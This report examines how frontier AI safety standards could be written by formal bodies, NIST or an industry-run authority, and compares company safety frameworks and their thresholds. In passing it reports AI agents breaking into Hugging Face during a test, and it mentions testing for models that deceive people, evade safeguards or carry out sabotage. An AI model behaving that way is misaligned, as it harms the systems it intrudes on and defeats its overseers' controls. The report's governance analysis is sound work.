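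The developers know the most about the subject, so their documents are a sensible place to start. But a committee that starts with what companies already do may just write down industry custom, which a court can find inadequate, as in *T.J. Hooper*. The word "framework" also suggests a standard for companies' processes rather than a limit on harm.

Outsiders can take part. ANSI invited academics and civil society to join, and the Denver panel included researchers from NIST and the University of California, Berkeley, alongside a Microsoft standards director. INCITS's AI committee is broader than the frontier industry. INCITS's *AI* lists officers from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft, and INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists members ranging from Apple and Nvidia to John Deere, Kaiser Permanente and the National Security Agency. Most of the members use AI or make kinds other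 than frontier models, and they may not want rules for frontier models to apply to their own products.

The Denver agenda calls the framework "newly approved". This most likely refers to approval of the project, since ANSI had asked for people to help develop the document only six weeks earlier. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers in Denver discussed how to write standards abstract enough to last, and how capability thresholds and threat modelling could stand in for data that doesn't exist yet. Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how someone could use a model to cause harm.

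Threat modelling could help a committee reach partial agreement. Biologists might agree on the steps needed to make a weapon, and even on where most amateurs fail. But their estimates of how much a model raises the chance of success could still differ tenfold, which is enough to reverse the result of the Hand formula.

ANSI gave no timetable, and the "202x" in the project's name is the usual placeholder for an unknown year of publication. ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months for a standard. INCITS doesn't have to follow ISO's schedule for a national project, but a similar pace would mean publication between December 2027 and June 2029. INCITS puts draft American standards out for public review, according to its *Standards Information*. No draft of this standard appears to have reached public review by early December 2026, and no ballot seems to have taken place.

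### Work in the international and European committees

INCITS's AI committee also represents the United States in SC 42, so it could later propose its framework as an international standard. SC 42 dates from 2017, and ANSI provides its secretariat, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026). SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that leaves each company to set its own limits.

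Two of SC 42's newer items come closer to frontier safety. One is a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, which means the subject isn't ready for a formal proposal. ISO cancels such an item if it doesn't reach the proposal stage within three years. The other is part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. It covers benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An agreed method for either would be a measurement standard, so a committee would still have to decide what result makes a model too dangerous to release.

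In Europe the work has more legal force. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, write AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and much of the work slipped into 2026. To catch up, the organisations' boards decided in October 2025 to hand several delayed drafts to small groups of experts and to allow publication straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second ballot.

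Even if JTC 21 finishes all of this work, it won't have written a standard for frontier models, because the Commission's request concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which would give developers who follow them a presumption of compliance, but the Commission does not appear to have requested one. Until one exists, the Act lets developers rely on the EU's code of practice.

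The European committee can't just adopt all of SC 42's documents either. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some international standards directly, but that others proved inadequate for the AI Act, partly because international management standards tend to address risks to the organisation, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. A company may eventually face a voluntary international standard and a different European one that is compulsory in practice.

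### NIST's drafts and its consortium

NIST is trying to shorten the slow early stages. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST asks the public which topics to tackle, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, and revises it after further rounds of comment. It then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. The committee starts with a detailed text, and people who can't attend years of meetings can influence that text by email. Unlike the practices for AI incidents that NIST helped issue directly, a zero draft is only a starting point for a standard that another body writes.

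NIST's first zero drafts cover general topics. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes templates for documenting datasets and models, which are open for comment until 16 September. ANSI calls this the first zero draft, but Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, counts two, including one on testing and evaluation. The testing draft is more useful for frontier safety. In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum welcomed an outline of it in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and offered its member firms' technical expertise. By July 2026, NIST was still collecting comments, and the standards body's own process had not begun.

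NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that helps it develop ways to measure AI. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium, with about 200 members, and grew to about 280. In May 2026 NIST expanded the consortium's scope and removed "safety" from its name. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the change followed the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration called for measurement science that would promote AI development. One of the six new task groups still covers chemical and biological security, and others cover testing and the science of evaluation.

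The consortium had about 200 new applicants by July, according to Schlenoff. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that organisations can join if they have expertise, products, data or models to contribute, and that NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. But the consortium isn't a substitute for a standards committee, because NIST admits members on a first-come, first-served basis and has no equivalent of ANSI's limit on each interest category. FedScoop found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't tell what it produced in its first two years.

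### Fifty interviews with standards experts

The best evidence on whether formal bodies can write such a standard comes from Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They deliberately chose people with different positions, including committee members, staff of rival industry groups, and users of standards in companies and governments. Committee members know the process best but have an interest in defending it. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

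The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures and generally thought international standards could play some role, but they described a weak incentive to use the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 has some users, but most international AI standards have few. Companies can choose from many similar documents by industry groups and government institutes, and several interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number.

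Participation is unequal. One expert said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some frontier developers had also stayed away. Interviewees said that OpenAI, for example, was largely absent because it had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. Its role in planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI suggests that it now sees a reason to work on standards, though through a body that developers would run.

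Wider participation can slow the work. Some interviewees complained that people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. ISO has faster procedures, including one in which an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think even these are too slow for AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the standard in their own interests. Europe's decision to skip a second ballot carries a similar risk.

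They advise formal bodies not to standardise the "leading edge". Committees would standardise settled matters, mostly procedures and management practices, and leave detailed technical specifications to industry groups and government institutes that can revise them quickly. A formal standard might require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, while another institution decides which tests to run this year.

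The study's detailed case is fairness in language models, which is an important limitation for the present question. The study doesn't claim that its findings apply everywhere. Fairness is unusually hard for an international committee because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee said that a system built to an American rule of thumb for hiring would be illegal in Britain. Committee members will not disagree in this way about whether mass casualties are acceptable.

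Catastrophic risk has other difficulties, though. Countries and companies may agree that an attack with a biological weapon would be terrible and still disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to one should stop a release. Fairness researchers can publish their test questions, but publishing a full test for weapons knowledge might help an attacker. The advice to separate settled matters from unsettled ones probably carries over, but the settled part of frontier safety consists mostly of procedures, which a company can follow and still be careless.

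ANSI's *Standards Readiness Phases* (Bernat, 2024) sets out five phases: premature, exploratory, planning, development and implementation. INCITS 594202x is formally in development, but much of the science of testing for catastrophic abilities still looks exploratory.

### What happens during a 36-month project

Even people who work on standards worry that the process is too slow. Mohsen Seifi, a vice president of the standards organisation ASTM, said that AI is "advancing faster than the standards infrastructure" needed to deploy it safely, as ANSI reported in March. Schlenoff noted in July that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents, which companies had been deploying since about 2024.

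To illustrate the mismatch, suppose that the length of task an AI model can complete doubles every four months. A 36-month project then spans nine doublings, a 512-fold increase. If the best model when the committee began could do a task that takes a skilled person one hour, the best model when the standard came out could do one that takes 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. An 18-month project would span four and a half doublings, about a 23-fold increase. This calculation assumes that the recent trend holds for the whole period, and a longer task isn't necessarily a more dangerous one.

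The delay would damage some parts of a standard more than others. A limit on harm, such as the hypothetical two-percentage-point limit on help with weapons work, means the same thing however capable the model is, and so does a rule that a named executive must approve each release. But a list of test questions might be useless by the time it is published, because every new model would answer all of them correctly. A list of safeguards designed for a chatbot might omit the controls needed for an agent that works unsupervised for weeks.

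This is why the Denver speakers wanted durable wording, but durable wording can be too vague to be useful. "The developer shall apply appropriate safeguards" will never go out of date, but it gives a court no more guidance than "reasonable care" does. A committee can avoid this only by giving specific answers to questions that last, such as how much harm is too much, and those are the questions its members are least likely to agree on.

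### The case for formal bodies, and where the expertise might come from

Some people have suggested bypassing formal bodies because they are slow, as engineers did with the internet. ISO tried to write internet standards in the 1980s and lost to a faster, less formal group, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the same approach would work for AI safety. Internet companies needed common standards because their networks wouldn't connect without them. A frontier developer's model works even if its competitors have no safeguards, so the pressure to adopt standards has to come from outside the industry. Formal bodies already have ties to governments and systems for certifying companies.

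The law also favours formal standards bodies. Since 1996, Congress has instructed US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. In the EU, only the recognised European standards organisations can produce a harmonised standard. A text written elsewhere would need new legislation or a formal body willing to adopt it.

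A formal process has a further advantage in court, because a committee that follows ANSI's rules has to answer objections in writing. If the committee left conversation monitoring out of the standard and a catastrophe followed, the victims' lawyers could look for any objection to the omission and the committee's reason for rejecting it. A developer could use the same record to show that critics had a chance to object. A private industry document comes with no such record unless its writers choose to keep one.

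None of this gives a committee the technical knowledge it lacks. ANSI (2025), in a submission on behalf of the US standards community, argued that partnerships between government and industry can speed up identifying which standards a technology needs, provided they have a clear mission and committed resources. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes more specifically that government AI institutes should supply the expertise. These institutes employ people who test frontier models, can convene companies, and answer to governments rather than shareholders. NIST (2026) explains that the US centre also has voluntary agreements that give it access to some models before release, which provides evidence few other members of a standards committee could have seen.

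The proposal includes three groups of countries, which could work in parallel. The first would consist of the governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. The second would add China and might work on incident response plans. The third would be open to every country and would suit subjects that benefit from broad participation, such as shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

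Small groups can move faster, but countries outside them have less reason to accept the results. The institutes often learn about a model under confidentiality agreements or in national security work, so they may be unable to show a committee why a particular test matters. Their priorities can also change with the government, as the American institute's name change in 2025 showed. The links between the institutes and the formal committees looked weak when Roberts and Ziosi did their research.

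A standard can cite another document with a date, which fixes one edition, or without a date, which means the current edition. A formal frontier AI standard could set the lasting requirements and cite, without a date, a testing specification that an institute revises every few months. The tests would then stay up to date without a new ballot. But whoever maintained the specification could make the standard stricter or weaker between ballots, and ANSI's rules on balance and objections wouldn't apply to them unless the committee insisted on it.

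## Writing the standard in an industry-run body

The developers could also write the standard together, without a formal committee. They know the models best, and they could probably agree on a text in months instead of years. But they would be writing rules for themselves, and for competitors who had no part in the discussion. One industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, already publishes safety guidance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to add a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

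### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its mandate is to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies share information about risks with each other and with governments. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists seven publications, from a 2023 explainer on red teaming to a June 2025 report on classifying risks and setting thresholds.

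These publications are guidance, so if one recommends testing for biological weapons capability before release, a member can skip the test without breaking any rule. The Forum doesn't certify models or audit its members. Outside experts can advise it, but they have no vote on the text and no right to a written answer to their objections. The publications may still have some indirect effect. A court could treat them as evidence of industry custom, and the committee working on INCITS 594202x, the formal US project on frontier risk, can borrow from them.

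### From a public proposal to a private plan

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would pay for most of it, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US.

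The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and attempts by a model to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Hassabis suggested updating them about every quarter. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

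The industry had a practical reason to want a predictable process. A month earlier, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. According to Axios, the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

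The Trump administration considered a public-private version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (2026), by Li Jia of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises later reporting on this. According to the article, the White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

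Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

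### What the Authority would do, and whether it exists

Li describes plans for the Authority to support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors.

The third task could matter more than it sounds. If a company has promised to test its models "before deployment", somebody has to decide whether letting its own staff use them counts as deployment. A model can do damage before any customer has access to it, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a test. A common definition would stop each company from choosing the reading that suits it.

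The working group hasn't settled whether the Authority would run tests itself. CAISI, as the US government's testing centre was then called, already did some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The Authority's role in qualifying auditors may overlap with Appia, another industry-backed effort. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. The Authority is also very unlikely to qualify any auditors in time for the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact. The companies that signed it have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

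As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be a plan. One news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but no larger outlet seems to have confirmed this. The working group had discussed several possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, but it had not yet approached some of the candidates. No charter, list of members or draft standard appears to be public.

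### How the plan compares with FINRA

Both Hassabis and the three companies took FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research explains in *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026)

FINRA's power comes from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 1983 nearly every broker that deals with the public has had to belong to one, and FINRA is now the only general association left. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business, whereas an AI developer expelled by the Authority could keep selling its models.

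The SEC also supervises FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules after public comment, hears appeals against penalties, and can revoke FINRA's registration. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with the power to keep models off the market would probably need similar supervision.

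| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None at first, then a legal requirement to pass the tests | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary testing at first, then compulsory for frontier models deployed in the US | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
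| Government agency above it | The SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None |

The stalled government version would have fixed only part of this. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't normally require private companies to join a private body. The SEC's authority over self-regulation covers the securities industry, so Congress would have had to extend that authority to AI.

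Legal powers haven't always made FINRA strict. Kahn cites FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year, while SLCG, a consultancy, counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but its figures suggest that a body funded by its members may hesitate to punish them.

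### Why competitors might want a common rule

A company might want a strict safety rule for the whole industry and still refuse to adopt it alone. Suppose two companies, A and B, each expect a profit of $10 billion. (All the figures are invented.) Following the rule costs a company $1 billion in testing and delays. Each company that ignores it creates a small risk of a catastrophe that would bring lawsuits and bans against the whole industry, at an expected cost of $2 billion to A and $2 billion to B. If only one company follows the rule, its models come out later and it loses $2 billion of profit to the other.

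| | B follows the rule | B ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | A: $9 billion, B: $9 billion | A: $5 billion, B: $10 billion |
| **A ignores the rule** | A: $10 billion, B: $5 billion | A: $6 billion, B: $6 billion |

Each company makes a profit of $9 billion if both follow the rule and $6 billion if both ignore it. But A makes $1 billion more by ignoring the rule, whatever B does. If B follows it, A makes $10 billion instead of $9 billion, and if B ignores it, A makes $6 billion instead of $5 billion. B faces the same choice, so without an agreement that binds them both, both ignore the rule and make $6 billion each.

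The problem arises because profit moves to the less careful company. If customers stayed put, A would follow the rule on its own, because it would spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes the same pattern among real AI developers, where cautious ones slow down to keep their voluntary commitments while less scrupulous ones skip risk assessments.

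A penalty of more than $1 billion for breaking the rule would solve the problem, because each company would then be better off following it, whatever the other did. Repeated dealings can also help, because A can threaten to abandon the rule if B cheats. But A has to be able to tell whether B has cheated, and incident reports and independent auditors would help with that.

### Expertise, speed and money

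Developers see dangerous behaviour in their own models before anyone else does. Their staff could tell a committee of outsiders in an afternoon that a test no longer works, while the committee might take a year to find out on its own. An industry body could also revise its tests quickly. On the quarterly schedule Hassabis suggested, it would update them twelve times during a 36-month formal standards project.

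Testing is expensive as well. Measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons to within two percentage points could take about 3,400 volunteers, and tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power. Hassabis argues that industry will have to provide most of the money, partly because the body would need to compete for technical staff. The government's own centre has had unstable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic.

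But a body that depends on three companies for its budget can't easily fail one of their models. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. The Authority could reduce this problem by requiring members to pay fees for several years, even if they resign after a bad result.

### Rules that suit the companies writing them

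When an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, critics call it regulatory capture. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are.

A single clause could badly hurt a competitor. For example, the standard might require every frontier developer to monitor conversations for signs of weapons work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could do this because most people use their models through the companies' own servers, but developers of open-weight models couldn't meet the standard, because anyone can download their models and run them privately.

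The clause might still be justified. Users can strip the safety training out of open-weight models, and the developer can't take back copies already downloaded. The same requirement could protect the public and remove a competitor, so the companies' motives don't tell us whether it is a good one. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of the developers' safety concerns are genuine, but he thinks nobody should let them form a "safety cartel".

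Hassabis would address worries about smaller competitors by exempting every model below the frontier. The effect of this exemption depends on where the body sets the qualifying score and how often it changes it. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the score stays the same, many open-weight developers will reach it within months. If it rises with the best models, the body will exempt new models as capable as those it was testing four months earlier, even though the danger hasn't gone away.

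Developers might also write a standard that is too weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that companies that could benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. A single standard could have both faults, with strict clauses on open weights and loose ones on companies' internal use of unreleased models.

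This can happen in formal bodies too. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to what they had done.

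The Authority could answer some of the criticism by copying ANSI's rules on balance and objections. A board with an independent majority would also help, but it is unclear from reports on the Authority whether the companies have kept that part of Hassabis's proposal.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use the same test for biological weapons risks is fairly safe legally, because courts weigh its effects on competition and a common test can help customers compare products. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it directly reduces what customers can buy. Hassabis's proposal included both kinds of agreement.

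Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would get a similar answer if they argued that racing each other is dangerous.

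Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety coordination. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He said people could see it as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

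The Center suggests that the White House Accord could work as the waiver, because it commits its signatories to meet regularly to establish standards. This seems doubtful, because a voluntary pact doesn't change the law. The administration can decide not to sue, but private plaintiffs can still seek three times their losses, so only Congress can grant a dependable exemption.

Under a 2004 federal law, a standards body that notifies the government of its work can limit the damages it might owe. The body must have open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, so a closed group of three developers would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't protect the companies that take part.

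Dropping government oversight also made the antitrust problem worse. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. No agency would supervise the Authority, so it could not use this argument. A narrow waiver from Congress could let companies share test methods and incident data while banning agreements on prices, customers and release dates. That would address much of Ferguson's concern, though it would rule out a coordinated slowdown.

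### Enforcement and missing members

Stan notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers for the Authority. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that industry self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory.

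Members could sign a contract with financial penalties. A Californian developer could also commit to the Authority's standard in its published safety framework, but the state's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the penalty needed to keep companies A and B to their rule. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. The agreement would cover only models already on the market, so it couldn't stop a dangerous release.

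The electricity industry shows how a voluntary scheme can become law. American power companies set up a council in 1968 to write voluntary reliability standards. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. Congress made such standards mandatory in 2005. The industry body still writes them, but a federal energy regulator must approve them, and companies that break them face fines. This arrangement is close to what Hassabis and Bengio want, although it took the blackout to bring it about.

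Anthropic is trying to get legislation sooner. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. The government could ask a judge to block a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. If Congress passed the bill, developers would have to accept outside review whether or not they belonged to the Authority.

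Nobody knows yet who will join. According to Li, the working group doesn't expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-weight developers, although the standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but joining a body that publishes guidance commits a company to much less than agreeing to be assessed against a standard.

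A standard can survive, up to a point, even if some developers don't follow it. Suppose a third company, C, ignores the rule that A and B have agreed to follow. A and B each spend $1 billion following the rule and bear $2 billion of risk from C's models, which leaves each with $7 billion before they lose any customers. If all three companies ignored the rule, A and B would each have $4 billion. The agreement is worth keeping unless C takes more than $3 billion in profit from each of them. A company with cheap models only four months behind the best might well take that much.

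## What existing safety frameworks already agree on

A committee drafting a frontier standard can start from a dozen company safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice. Their procedures are very similar. Nearly all of them have the developer identify the worst risks, test for them, add protections and put somebody in charge. They differ on how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protection, and on how strong that protection must be. Companies also rewrite their frameworks often, and by mid-2026 several of the largest had weakened their promises to stop work on a model they could not make safe.

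### The common structure

METR identified nine common elements in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, and counted how many frameworks contain each one.

| Element | What the developer undertakes to do | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Stop outsiders from stealing the model | 11 |
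| Deployment safeguards | Stop users from misusing the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold back a dangerous model until protections are ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building the model until protections are ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test hard enough to bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Test at set points, such as before release | 9 |
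| Accountability | Give people inside or outside the company oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the framework periodically | 12 |

Under these frameworks, a developer first works out how someone could use a model to cause mass casualties and which model abilities that would require. Those abilities become the threshold. The developer then tests each new model and, if one reaches the threshold, either adds protections or holds the model back. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

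METR counted whether a framework has an element, so a vague sentence scores the same as a detailed plan. The lowest count is worrying because a developer that doesn't test hard enough can miss a dangerous ability, and then none of its other promises take effect. The Frontier Model Forum also sees growing consensus on the high-level structure, but significant variation in how companies carry it out.

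The frameworks are similar partly because sixteen companies made a joint promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, eight of the twenty had still not published one.

### Four frameworks compared

The table compares the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

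| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| What a threshold describes | An ability or a use that calls for stronger protection | "High" adds significantly to an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" opens a new one | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route | Four levels of ability, from low to critical |
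| What must follow | The company carries out its own plans, and stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Stronger security, and a case for safety before release | Mitigations before release, and a pause if the company can't reduce the risk enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | A corporate governance body | Executive officers |
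| When the company may depart from it | It has no unconditional duty to meet the industry-wide recommendations | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | When other developers don't adopt similar protocols | No stated exception for rivals' conduct |

AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted OpenAI's exception for cases where rivals are careless when the company introduced it in April 2025. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the same risk anyway.

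Cyberattacks show how much a framework's choice of risks can matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed the company's new model, Astra, at the Critical level because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos in similar terms, so Mythos might well have crossed OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, although its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks and its table of thresholds didn't require the restriction.

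OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's new monitoring system alone added about 20% to computing costs.

Both companies also keep a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU code, and left practices that go beyond the law in its older framework. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. California's attorney general probably can't enforce a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy, which is one of the complaints from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that the blogger thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also says Anthropic's compliance framework is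 weaker than its policy and has no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models.

### Help with biological weapons

All four companies have a threshold for models that help people make biological weapons. Their thresholds for help with known weapons sound similar but measure different things.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
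| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Significantly" | Not stated | Obtaining and deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI | Causing harm in set scenarios |
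| Microsoft, High | People with some scientific education | "Meaningful" | Not stated | Developing and delivering a known weapon |

Suppose a trial finds that 15% of biology graduates can produce a known toxin with a new model's help, compared with 10% of graduates who have only the tools of 2021. The toxin could kill a few dozen people, and nobody has tested whether the graduates could spread it. (The figures are invented.)

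OpenAI could reasonably decide that the model had crossed its threshold, because it helped people with basic training create a known threat. Anthropic could decide that the model was still some way below its own threshold, because a few dozen deaths fall well short of catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many people might try such an attack and how much extra harm they would do. Microsoft would need evidence about delivery as well as production. One developer would have to add safeguards before release and another might not, even though both had the same trial results and applied their frameworks honestly.

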